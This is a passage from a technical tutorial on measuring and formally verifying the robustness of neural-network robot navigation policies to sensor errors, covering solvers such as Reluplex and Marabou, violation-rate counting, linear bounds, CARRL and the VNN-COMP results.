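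The agent picks its pixel before this noise is added, so the noise cannot change that decision. It can affect later decisions, because the robot ends up somewhere else and sees different images. The test therefore measures how well the whole system performs when the robot reaches slightly wrong places, and 0.2 is not a lower bound on the policy's robustness threshold. Finding that threshold would require perturbing the camera images and checking whether the agent still picks the same pixel, or one close enough to it.

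### Success rates and changed decisions

An agent can change many decisions and still reach its goal. Jiang and colleagues ran ETPNav on a real robot in a laboratory, and it reached the goal in 25 steps under normal conditions. It needed 50 steps in dim light with camera noise, and 52 when the camera image was lost intermittently. All three runs count as successes, although the last two took at least twice as many steps as the first.

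Path efficiency reveals some of these changes. In the tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, level 3 motion blur left the camera agent's success rate at 99%, but a score that also compares the agent's path with the shortest path fell from 83.5 to 80.6 out of 100. Even this score can stay the same when a decision changes, if the new path is as short as the old one.

Success rates can also stay the same because gains and losses cancel out. If an agent succeeds in 60% of episodes both with and without a perturbation, the outcome could have changed in up to 80% of them, because the 40% that failed without the perturbation could all succeed with it while another 40% go from success to failure. A tester can detect these changes by comparing results episode by episode.

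Robot arms show a similar effect. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) compares π0.5 and VLANeXt, two vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into robot movements. On a set of long tasks, π0.5 succeeded more often than VLANeXt when the background, camera, robot or sensors changed, but the jerkiness of its movements also increased more than VLANeXt's.

A changed decision also doesn't always matter. If an agent that can turn 15 degrees or move forward 25 cm moves and then turns, instead of turning and then moving, its first action is different, but it ends up facing the same way and only 6.5 cm from where it would have been. Later observations can also lead the agent to correct a real mistake. But Sohail and colleagues point out that a series of small deviations can add up to a failure even when no single output changes much.

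### What to record

Most of these experiments could produce upper bounds on thresholds with some extra measurements.

| Study | Perturbation sizes | Main results recorded | Needed for thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Two of five levels for most image corruptions | Success, path efficiency, collisions | Actions on clean and corrupted copies of the same frame, at every level |
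| Ying and colleagues | One per sensor | Reward, success, path efficiency | Whether each action changes, at several sizes |
| Jiang and colleagues | One default strength per dataset for sensor corruptions | Success, path efficiency | Actions at many strengths, with each strength converted to a physical unit |
| Li and Jiang | A limit per pixel, with no value given | New failures, path efficiency, distance from the goal | The value of the limit, and the smallest pattern that changes each action |
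| Sohail and colleagues | Under 10% of pixels, with fixed noise strength | Average steering change, leaving the track | Steering change on each image, compared with a tolerance |
| Feng and colleagues | Three noise levels | Success | Noise in the model's own inputs, and the pixel chosen each time |

The comparison has to use the same observation with and without the perturbation. If the agent runs separately under each condition, the first changed decision sends the two runs to different places, and they no longer see the same scene. The tester should therefore save the observations from an unperturbed run and perturb those. If the agent remembers earlier frames, the tester must also save its memory.

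*ScheNav* (2026), a study of agents that search for objects, uses this kind of replay to compare models. It ran each model on the same 97 decisions along identical routes and recorded reversals of direction and the margin of the top choice. The full model reversed direction by more than 90 degrees in 10.1% of cases, compared with 45.6% for an earlier version, and its margin was 3.4 times as large. A tester could measure thresholds by replaying each decision on a single model with increasingly large perturbations.

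The results should include observations where the search found no counterexample. For the lidar robot specified earlier, where a size of 1 means errors at their specified limits, a report on 100 saved observations might read:

- 12 decisions changed at size 0.3 or below
- 31 more changed between 0.3 and 1
- 57 did not change in 3,000 random draws and one gradient search at size 1

The first 43 observations each have an upper bound on their threshold. For the other 57, the search found no counterexample but did not prove that none exists, so the tester cannot enter 1 as either an upper or a lower bound. Omitting these 57 observations would make the policy look less robust than the tests suggest, because only the decisions that changed would remain.

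## Computing exact thresholds for small networks

In the sample report, 57 of the 100 saved observations had neither a counterexample nor a proof. If the network is small, a solver can find one or the other for each of them. A solver is a program that either finds values that meet a list of mathematical conditions or proves that no such values exist.

### What a solver receives and returns

The tester gives the solver the network and its weights, a range for each input, and the opposite of what the tester hopes to prove. To prove that the robot keeps moving forward, for example, the tester enters the condition that left or right scores at least as high as forward. If the solver finds readings within the ranges that meet this condition, they are a counterexample, which the tester can confirm by running the policy on them. If no such readings exist, no allowed perturbation changes the decision.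 Papers usually label the first result SAT, for satisfiable, and the second UNSAT.

For the lidar robot specified earlier, suppose one beam reads 0.40 m in a saved observation. The limit for close readings is 25 mm, so this beam's range is 0.375 to 0.425 m at a perturbation size of 1, and 0.385 to 0.415 m at 0.6. The tester can compute ranges for the other eight inputs the same way, then run one query for each of the two rival actions.

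A solver can test safety with almost the same query it uses to test robustness. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a lidar robot that has an obstacle straight ahead and must not move forward, whatever the sensor error within some limit. The survey notes that this query may be equivalent to a robustness query. With three actions, however, the two can differ, because a robot that originally turns left could switch to turning right, which changes its decision without causing a collision.

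### Splitting on ReLU units

A network's weighted sums are linear, and solvers handle large sets of linear conditions quickly. ReLU units are harder to handle because each can be on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero). Once the solver assumes a setting for every unit, the whole network is linear and the solver can settle that case. However, it may have to try every combination of settings, which makes 2ⁿ cases for n units.

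Take a policy with two ReLU units and the margin

1 − ReLU(d₁ + d₂) − ReLU(d₁ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the errors in two readings, each between −r and r. Two units make four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 − 2d₁ | 1 − 2r, at d₁ = r |
| On | Off | 1 − d₁ − d₂ | 1 − 2r, at d₁ = d₂ = r |
| Off | On | 1 − d₁ + d₂ | 1 − 2r, at d₁ = r and d₂ = −r |
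| Off | Off | 1 | 1 |

The worst margin is therefore 1 − 2r. It reaches zero at r = 0.5, which is the exact robustness threshold.

A solver can often skip some of the cases. At r = 0.2, neither unit can output more than 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.2 and the solver doesn't need to split. At r = 0.4, each unit can output up to 0.8, so the solver has to split on the first unit. If that unit is off, the second can lower the margin only to 0.2, which settles two of the four cases at once. The solver needs a second split only if the first unit is on.

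Without such shortcuts, there would soon be too many cases to check as networks grow. The TurtleBot3 policies of Amir and colleagues have 32 ReLU units and therefore about 4.3 billion cases. A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Binary search over the perturbation size

One query settles only one perturbation size, so finding the threshold takes a binary search, as described earlier. For the two-unit policy, suppose the tester knows only that the threshold is below 1.2:

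- r = 0.6 gives a counterexample, so the threshold is at most 0.6
- r = 0.3 gives a proof, so it is between 0.3 and 0.6
- r = 0.45 gives a proof, so it is between 0.45 and 0.6
- r = 0.525 gives a counterexample, so it is between 0.45 and 0.525
- r = 0.4875 gives a proof, so it is between 0.4875 and 0.525

Seven more queries would narrow the gap to about 0.0003.

Starting from the smallest counterexample that an ordinary search has found saves queries, because its size is already an upper bound on the threshold. Measuring each counterexample the solver returns also saves queries, because it can lower the upper bound below the r that was queried. If the query at r = 0.6 returns d₁ = 0.55 and d₂ = 0.1, the largest error is 0.55, so the upper bound drops to 0.55 instead of 0.6.

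Queries near the threshold are often the slowest, because the worst margin is close to zero and rough estimates cannot determine whether it is positive or negative. If a query runs out of time, the two bounds stay the same, and the tester can report the range between them.

### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to avoid most of the splitting. The name combines ReLU with simplex, a standard method for solving linear problems. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables and at first ignores the link between them. It looks for values that meet all the linear conditions, then repairs units whose output does not match their input. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times.

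On the two-unit policy with r = 0.6, Reluplex might begin with both errors at zero and the first unit's output at 1.1, which makes the margin −0.1. But that unit's input is d₁ + d₂ = 0, so its output should be zero. Reluplex can fix this by changing the errors to d₁ = 0.6 and d₂ = 0.5, which raises the input to 1.1. The second unit's input is now 0.1, so its output also has to rise to 0.1, and the margin falls to −0.2. Each unit's output now matches its input, so Reluplex has found a counterexample without splitting.

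A proof usually needs splits. Reluplex narrows the range of each variable as it works, and it doesn't need to split on a unit whose input can no longer change sign. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the ranges were narrow enough that the rest needed no splits.

Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were meant to replace a lookup table of over 2 GB with less than 3 MB of weights. Each has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five instructions: turn weakly left, strongly left, weakly right or strongly right, or carry on. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex finished all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while Gurobi, the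 best general-purpose solver, finished three.

Katz and colleagues then measured robustness at five arbitrary observations on one of the networks, with perturbation sizes from 0.01 to 0.1. At two observations, the threshold lies between 0.025 and 0.05. At the other three, no perturbation up to 0.1 changes the instruction. The paper gives these sizes without units and applies the same limit to each of the network's five inputs, so they do not convert directly to metres of distance or degrees of heading.

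The time per query rose steeply with the size of the allowed input change, because wider input ranges leave more units that could be either on or off. At one observation, the proof took 6 seconds for a size of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and about four hours for 0.1. Finding a counterexample tended to be quicker than proving that none exists, because the solver can stop at the first one. At another observation, Reluplex found a counterexample of size 0.05 or less in 24 seconds but needed 609 seconds to prove that none exists up to 0.025.

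Katz and colleagues also tried to bound the effect of a perturbation at all observations at once by giving the solver two copies of the network with slightly different inputs. This doubles the number of ReLU units and no longer restricts the search to one small region, and they succeeded only on small networks.

The proof by Katz and colleagues that the general problem is NP-complete uses ReLU units to do logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

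1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when all three are 0, so it computes "a or b or c". Out of such pieces, they could turn any puzzle from a well-known hard class, 3-SAT, into a network and a query about it. A solver that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every one of these puzzles.

Reluplex rounds its numbers, as most fast software does. Katz and colleagues had it check the accumulated error regularly and correct the calculation if the error grew too large, but they acknowledge that these checks and corrections do not make the proofs strictly sound.

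Later tools that build on this work include Marabou, which extends Reluplex, and NeuralSAT. Marzari and colleagues list both as sound and complete. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex algorithm to convolutional networks, which most camera policies use. For networks with many thousands of ReLU units, testers mostly rely on faster methods that compute only a lower bound.

### A solver applied to 780 robot policies

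Amir and colleagues used Marabou to choose among policies for the seven-beam TurtleBot3. Each policy had nine inputs and two layers of 16 ReLU units. They trained the policies with DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept 260 from each method. All 780 had reached their target in at least 96% of training runs, so success rates were little help in choosing among them.

They checked six properties of every policy, for a total of 4,680 queries. Three properties concern collisions. The robot must not move forward if an obstacle is less than 18.5 cm away, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side, and every other beam measures at least 20 cm. The queries allow any target direction and any readings within these ranges, so they cover far more than the neighbourhood of one observation.

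The other three properties concern endless turning on the spot. The robot might alternate between right and left turns, or it might keep turning the same way. Finding a full circle of twelve 30-degree turns requires twelve linked copies of the network, with 384 ReLU units in total. Amir and colleagues simplified the links by also spacing the beams 30 degrees apart, so after each turn six of the seven readings shift to the neighbouring beam and only one is new.

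Collision queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes, and twelve-step queries a few hours. Amir and colleagues set a limit of 12 hours, and 9.6% of all queries reached it. All of those were twelve-step queries, so the solver did not settle about 29% of that type.

The table gives the number of policies that violated each property. Where some queries did not finish, it also gives the number that did.

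| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead and to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead and to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Endless right and left turns | 260 | 145 | 214 of 259 |
| Endless left turns | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Endless right turns | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

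In total, 752 policies violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. Only two, both trained with PPO, violated none.

Policies that could not circle endlessly sometimes became able to after more training. Amir and colleagues, who had saved each policy at five stages of training, counted 21 such changes with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO.

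A violation requires only one bad combination of readings and target direction, and some of those combinations may be rare in real rooms. These results therefore do not mean that 96% of the policies would often hit obstacles. Measuring how common the bad combinations are requires a different method, described below.

The proofs are also weaker than they look because the collision queries used the slack mentioned earlier. A policy that passed may still drive forward into an obstacle if the score for forward exceeds the others by no more than the slack. Rerunning the queries with zero slack on the two policies that passed would show whether either one can do this.

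### How many violations a gradient search missed

The solver found 2,126 violations of the collision properties. Amir and colleagues ran a gradient search on the same policies with the same slack, and it found 1,421, or 67% as many. The search found 88% as many violations as the solver for Reinforce policies, but only 53% for DDQN and 58% for PPO. A tester who relied on this search would have passed hundreds of policies on properties they violate.

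The two-unit policy shows one way a gradient search can fail. If the search starts at d₁ = −0.1 and d₂ = 0, both units are off and the margin is 1 everywhere nearby. The gradient is zero, so the search has no direction to follow and never reaches the counterexamples beyond d₁ = 0.5.

A stronger search would probably have missed fewer violations. This one started only from the centre of each range and took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could move an input by at most 0.4. The target direction runs from 0 to 1 on the network's scale, so the search could not reach the extreme directions, which are 0.5 from the centre. Using several starting points and more steps would take little extra computation.

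Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a physical TurtleBot3 and confirmed that the ones the solver had flagged misbehaved. They present these trials in a short video and do not give the number of runs or failures. The trials are good evidence that the counterexamples can occur on a real robot, but they do not show how often this would happen.

### The distance at which the robot moves forward

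A policy that avoids collisions by staying far from everything may take long detours or fail to reach a target near a wall. Amir and colleagues therefore measured how close an obstacle straight ahead can be before a policy no longer moves forward. With the obstacle at a given distance and enough space around the robot, the solver looked for any readings that would make the policy move forward. A binary search of about seven queries between 0.18 m and 1 m found, to within 0.01 m, the shortest distance at which such readings exist. Almost all the searches finished within minutes.

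The thresholds of the two policies that had passed all six checks differed by about a factor of two. One policy may move forward when the obstacle is slightly more than 0.42 m away, while the other never does when the obstacle is closer than 0.88 m.

These distances differ from robustness thresholds, although a binary search produced both. A threshold is measured from one particular observation, whereas the 0.42 m figure is the distance at which at least one combination of the other readings makes the robot move forward. With most combinations, the robot might still turn. The measurement also assumes that the readings are correct, so it describes how the policy responds to real obstacles rather than to errors in the readings.

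Still, the 0.88 m figure limits the effect of some errors. Suppose the more cautious policy faces an obstacle 0.60 m ahead and turns left. The front beam would have to read at least 0.28 m too long before the robot could move forward, provided the other inputs stay within the query's ranges. But a smaller error might make the robot turn right instead of left, so 0.28 m is not a lower bound on the threshold.

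Amir and colleagues did not compute robustness thresholds, but the solver they used could. Their collision queries covered much wider ranges than a few centimetres of lidar error and still finished in seconds. Checking the 57 unsettled observations in the sample report at size 1 would take two queries each, or 114 in total, which is under ten minutes at 5 seconds per query. Finding all 100 thresholds to within 0.01, up to a size of 1, would take about 1,400 queries, or two hours.

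### Measuring how much of a region is safe

A threshold gives the size of the smallest error that changes the decision, but not how common such errors are beyond that size. For the two-unit policy, the errors allowed at r = 0.6 form a square with sides of 1.2 and an area of 1.44. The decision changes throughout the strip where d₁ is above 0.5, which has an area of 0.12, and in two small triangles next to it, each with an area of 0.005. The total area is 0.13, or about 9% of the square.

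The two-sensor robot from the first worked example had a threshold of 0.2 m. If its errors can reach 0.24 m, that limit is also 20% above the threshold, but only 1.4% of possible errors change its decision. A tester who compared only the limits with the thresholds would judge the two policies equally fragile.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, call this share the violation rate and give a method for computing it exactly. A solver checks whether a region contains both inputs that violate the property and inputs that satisfy it. If it does, the method cuts the region in half and checks each half, repeating until every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. With the two-unit policy at r = 0.6, the half of the square where d₁ is negative is safe because the margin there is at least 0.4. The part with d₁ between 0 and 0.3 is also safe, with a margin of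 at least 0.1. Two cuts therefore classify three-quarters of the square.

Exact counting soon becomes too slow. It took more than three hours for networks with only two inputs and 64 ReLU units, and did not finish within 24 hours for similar networks with five inputs. Marzari and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as finding a single counterexample, and probably much harder.

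An alternative to the exact count is an estimate with a known chance of error. The method cuts the region in two so that each part holds about half of the violations found by sampling, then keeps one part at random. It repeats this until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count, then doubles that count once for every cut. One run can be far off, so the method repeats the process 350 times, lowers each result slightly and keeps the smallest. This gives a lower bound on the number of violations that is correct with a probability of at least 99%. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound. For one of the five-input networks on which the exact count had failed, the method put the violation rate between 8.4% and 13.2% after about two hours.

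To retrain a policy or override its bad decisions, it helps to know which inputs cause failures as well as what share do. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that divides a region of inputs into boxes and draws 3,500 random inputs from each. The method labels a box safe if all the sampled inputs satisfy the property and unsafe if they all violate it. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in two and tests each half. It leaves out boxes that are still mixed when they reach a minimum size.

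They applied this to three navigation policies, each with 22 inputs, two layers of 64 ReLU units and five actions. The region represented a dangerous situation, such as an obstacle in front of the robot, and the property was that it does not choose the unsafe action.

| Policy | Safe share, from boxes | Safe boxes | Time | Safe share, from a million random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.72% | 545 | 60.6 s | 67.59% |
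| 2 | 100% | 1 | 0.4 s | 100% |
| 3 | 52.95% | 845 | 75.5 s | 55.93% |

A check that only looks for one counterexample would report a violation for both policies 1 and 3, although policy 3 has about a third more unsafe inputs. If the tester only wants the share of unsafe inputs, plain random sampling is the better choice. It took about half a second per policy, and with a million inputs its error is around 0.1 percentage points. The boxes from the slower method also show where the safe inputs are.

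A box labelled safe may still contain failures, because the method guarantees only that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of each box is unsafe. As with the 3/n rule for random sampling, a rare worst case can lie in that 0.5%, so the boxes do not provide a certified radius. For policy 2, Marzari and colleagues confirmed the result with a formal verifier, VeriNet, and only that check proves that the region contains no violations.

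Marzari, Trotti and colleagues later used unsafe boxes to correct a policy while it runs (*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, 2025). If the policy's next action would take the robot into an unsafe region or too close to an obstacle, a separate controller changes the robot's speed or direction. They tested this on a TurtleBot3 and a simulated water-monitoring drone and report no safety violations after deployment. The correction makes the robot safer but doesn't raise the policy's own robustness threshold, because the network still makes the same decisions.

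All these shares treat every input in the region as equally likely, but small sensor errors are usually more common than large ones. If the two errors in the two-unit policy follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.3, then r = 0.6 is the 2σ limit discussed earlier. The decision then has about a 5.5% chance of changing, including errors beyond the limit, compared with 9% when all errors within the limit are equally likely. For larger networks, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for computing guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe output, given a distribution of inputs. A tester who has measured the sensor's errors can use the measured distribution instead of a uniform one.

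## Proving lower bounds for larger networks

Most camera policies have too many ReLU units for an exact solver, so testers usually compute a range that must contain the margin. A range entirely above zero certifies the decision. If part of the range is below zero, the result is inconclusive, because the computed range may be wider than the true one.

The two-unit policy with the margin 1 − ReLU(d₁ + d₂) − ReLU(d₁ − d₂) is small enough to work through by hand. Its exact threshold is 0.5, so a method that certifies a smaller radius underestimates the threshold by the difference.

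### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible values of every number the network computes. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. To find the lowest value, it does the reverse. A ReLU unit replaces any negative end of its range with zero.

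If both errors in the two-unit policy can reach 0.3, the ranges are:

- d₁ and d₂: −0.3 to 0.3
- d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂: −0.6 to 0.6
- each ReLU output: 0 to 0.6
- margin: −0.2 to 1

This bound is inconclusive, although the true worst margin is 0.4. For errors up to r, each ReLU output can reach 2r, so the lower bound on the margin is 1 − 4r. This certifies the decision for errors below 0.25, half the true threshold.

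The loss arises because the intervals do not record that both units depend on the same two errors. The first unit outputs 2r only if d₂ = r, and the second only if d₂ = −r, so they cannot both output 2r at once. In a deep network, such losses multiply from layer to layer. If each of ten layers made the ranges 1.5 times too wide, the final range would be about 58 times too wide.

### Straight-line bounds

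A better method keeps each bound as a formula in the input errors, so that terms can cancel. This is easy for a ReLU unit that is always on or always off within the allowed range, because its output then equals its input or zero. If the unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output lies on or below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

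In the two-unit policy, l = −2r and u = 2r, so the line is z/2 + r. Adding the lines for both units gives

(d₁ + d₂)/2 + r + (d₁ − d₂)/2 + r = d₁ + 2r.

The second error cancels out, which removes the contradiction in the interval method. Since d₁ is at most r, the two outputs add up to at most 3r. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 3r, which raises the certified radius to 1/3.

The remaining loss is the gap between the line and the ReLU. If d₁ = r and d₂ = 0, each unit outputs r, but the line allows 1.5r. The two gaps add up to r, which is the difference between this bound and the true worst case of 1 − 2r.

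When a unit's output raises the margin, the method uses a line below the ReLU instead. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 works, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the verifier α,β-CROWN, which adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent. The adjustment doesn't change the bound for the two-unit policy because both outputs lower the margin.

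### Splitting the problem into cases

If the bound is inconclusive, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem and computes a new bound for each part. At r = 0.4, the straight-line bound for the two-unit policy is −0.2, so the verifier has to split on the ReLU units, as the exact solver did. Splitting on both units recovers the threshold of 0.5.

A verifier can also split the range of an input. Cutting the range of d₁ at 0 and 0.2 produces three parts:

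| Range of d₁ | Range of each ReLU input | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0 | −0.8 to 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 0 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.04 |

Splitting the input ranges improves the bounds because a line fits the ReLU more closely when the unit is on or off for most of its range. This approach suits a lidar policy with a few readings. But an image has thousands of inputs, and halving the ranges of just 30 of them makes over a billion parts, so verifiers usually split on ReLU units instead.

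Some parts of the input region need no further work even when the overall bound is inconclusive. At r = 0.4, the straight-line formula for the margin is 0.2 − d₁, which is positive whenever d₁ is below 0.2. The verifier can discard that part and recompute the bound only for d₁ between 0.2 and 0.4, where the table shows that it succeeds. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues added this step, called clipping, to α,β-CROWN in *Clip-and-Verify*. Kaulen and colleagues report that clipping can more than halve the time α,β-CROWN takes to verify the stability of a neural controller.

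### A formula for an action's worst-case value

In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How apply straight-line bounds to the network of a robot that avoids pedestrians. The network estimates each action's value, which is the total reward the robot can expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. They use the bounds to find how low that value could be if the sensor readings are wrong.

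The calculation starts by finding the range of every ReLU unit's input. It then works backwards from the value of one action:

1. Write the value as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last layer of ReLU units.
2. Replace each output with a line. A unit that is always on keeps its weight, and one that is always off drops out. An undecided unit has its weight multiplied by u/(u − l). If the weight is negative, the upper line also adds a constant that lowers the bound.
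3. Write each unit's input as a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, and repeat until only the sensor readings are left.

The result is one linear formula that never exceeds the network's value anywhere in the allowed range:

value ≥ A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + … + c.

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the possible true readings, and the A's and c come from the steps above. If the sensor shows s₁ with an error of up to ε₁, then x₁ can be anywhere from s₁ − ε₁ to s₁ + ε₁. The worst case is the low end if A₁ is positive and the high end if it is negative. Either way, the error lowers the formula by ε₁|A₁|. Doing this for every reading gives

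worst-case value ≥ A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … + c − (ε₁|A₁| + ε₂|A₂| + …).

With a Euclidean limit, the part in brackets becomes the square root of the sum of the squares of its terms.

The same formula works for a margin. For the two-unit policy, A₁ = −1, A₂ = 0 and c = 1 − 2r, so the lower bound is again 1 − 3r. Using a separate error limit for each reading can improve the bound. If the second reading is exact, each ReLU input ranges only from −ε₁ to ε₁, and the bound becomes 1 − 2ε₁. This certifies the decision for errors up to 0.5 in the first reading, which is the true threshold.

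To certify a decision, a tester should bound the margin, which is the difference between two actions' values, directly instead of bounding each value separately and subtracting. Suppose the values are 3 + 5x and 2 + 5x, where x is an error between -0.2 and 0.2. Their ranges, 2 to 4 and 1 to 3, overlap, so the separate bounds are inconclusive. But the margin is always 1, because the error affects both values equally.

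*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019), an earlier version of the work, cites evidence that its underlying method, Fast-Lin, is 33 to 14,000 times faster than exact verification on small networks and comes within 10% of the true bound. A tester can't count on that accuracy for every policy. The straight-line radius for the two-unit policy is a third too small, and the handwritten-digit networks described earlier had much larger gaps between their upper and lower bounds.

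### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A robustness check can show that a decision might change, but the robot still has to act. Everett and colleagues therefore look for the action with the best worst case. Their algorithm, CARRL, computes the lower bound for every action and takes the action with the highest one.

Suppose a robot is approaching a pedestrian whose position it knows only roughly:

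| Action | Value at the observed position | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Turn | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The original policy goes straight because 0.9 is higher than 0.7, but CARRL turns because the turn is worth at least 0.6 wherever the pedestrian really is within the error limit.

CARRL also limits how much the robot can lose by this choice. The best action for the pedestrian's true position is worth at most 1.0, the highest upper bound in the table, and the turn is worth at least 0.6, so the loss is at most 0.4. This bound is loose, because reaching the goal in the simulation earns 1 and a collision subtracts 0.25. It also assumes that the network's values are correct, which training does not ensure.

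CARRL is in effect a new policy, and a small change in the observation can still switch its action if the lower bounds of two actions are nearly equal. Neither its choice of action nor the limit on the loss is a certified radius, so a tester would have to measure CARRL's robustness threshold separately.

### Results in the pedestrian simulation

The network had two layers of 64 ReLU units, and the robot moved at 1 m/s. In the main tests, a pedestrian walked straight to a goal without making way. Everett and colleagues shifted the pedestrian's observed position, either at random or with a gradient-based attack meant to make the robot take its worst action. They averaged 100 trials for each of five random seeds.

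Without CARRL, collisions became much more frequent as the errors grew. Raising CARRL's assumed error limit reduced collisions. The average reward rose until the limit reached about 0.1 (presumably in metres, given the robot's speed) and dropped sharply above about 0.2. At a limit of 2.0, the robot moved away from the pedestrian and did not reach its goal.

High limits cause problems partly because the bounds become loose, and partly because very cautious actions can take the robot into situations unlike those it was trained on, where the network's values are less reliable. A user therefore needs a realistic estimate of the sensor error, since a generous safety factor can make the robot useless.

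The best limit under attack was close to the size of the attack. Under random noise it was lower than the largest possible error, because random errors are usually smaller than that, while the attack always used the full amount. In the cart-and-pole simulation, an attack cut the average score from 200 to 105, and a limit of 0.1 restored it to 200.

CARRL also reduced collisions when the pedestrian deliberately tried to hit the robot. The observed positions were exact in these tests, but CARRL's caution about position still made the robot keep a greater distance. The gain in reward was smaller than in the tests with false positions.

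Everett and colleagues also tried tighter bounds from a linear-programming solver, which optimises over all the linear conditions together instead of fixing one pair of lines for each unit. Over 60 episodes, the two versions chose the same action more than 99% of the time for error limits below 0.1, but disagreed more often as the limit rose above that. The faster, looser bounds were therefore good enough for choosing actions when errors were small, though they might not give the same certified radius.

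CARRL took an average of 1.85 milliseconds to choose an action on one desktop processor, compared with 0.30 for the original network. Bounding the margins against the ten rival actions should take about as long as bounding all 11 action values, so a ten-step binary search would take about 20 milliseconds per observation, or about 10 seconds for a 500-step route. A tester could easily compute a certified radius for every decision on a route with a policy this small.

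### What verifiers can handle

Each year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verification tools by giving them all the same problems. For each problem, a tool tries to determine whether a network has a property, such as always choosing the same class, for every input in a given range. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Every problem has a time limit, and the limits for a set of problems should add up to no more than six hours.

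α,β-CROWN won the 2025 competition, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Kaulen and colleagues write that the best tools increasingly rely on the same approach, combining straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers at Stony Brook University created with the coding agent Claude Code in two months. It settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error.

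SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs a gradient search for counterexamples and then computes straight-line bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. It found so few proofs partly because it ran without a graphics processor, and several sets of problems also leave out cases that simple bounds can prove. Still, when straight-line bounds are inconclusive, a tester has good reason to try a full verifier before concluding that a policy is fragile.

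The table lists problems from control, driving or robot vision, along with two that show the limits on size. For most of them, the time limit is an average, the total time divided by the number of problems.

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 27 s |
| Safety of nine control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | About 90 s |
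| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min |
| Estimating the distance to a car ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min |
| Recognising traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 min |
| Recognising objects indoors as the camera moves | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min |
| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
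| Classifying photographs with VGG16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 min |

The 2026 competition also added 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, with about 100 seconds for each. No tool scored higher than α,β-CROWN on these problems.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify, because the number of inputs that vary also matters. Some problems for VGG16 change only a single pixel. The networks for the taxiing aircraft and the car ahead include an image generator, so only four or five numbers vary instead of thousands of pixels. For the aircraft, these are its sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that change the scenery. Proofs for these two networks cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

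Transformers, the type of network behind vision-language navigators, are still difficult to verify. The two in the competition have only two or three layers, and Qwen's 4-billion-parameter navigator is more than 50,000 times larger than either. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. The two networks classify about 60% of clean images correctly, and the verification problems allow each pixel to change by at most 1 on the 0 to 255 scale.

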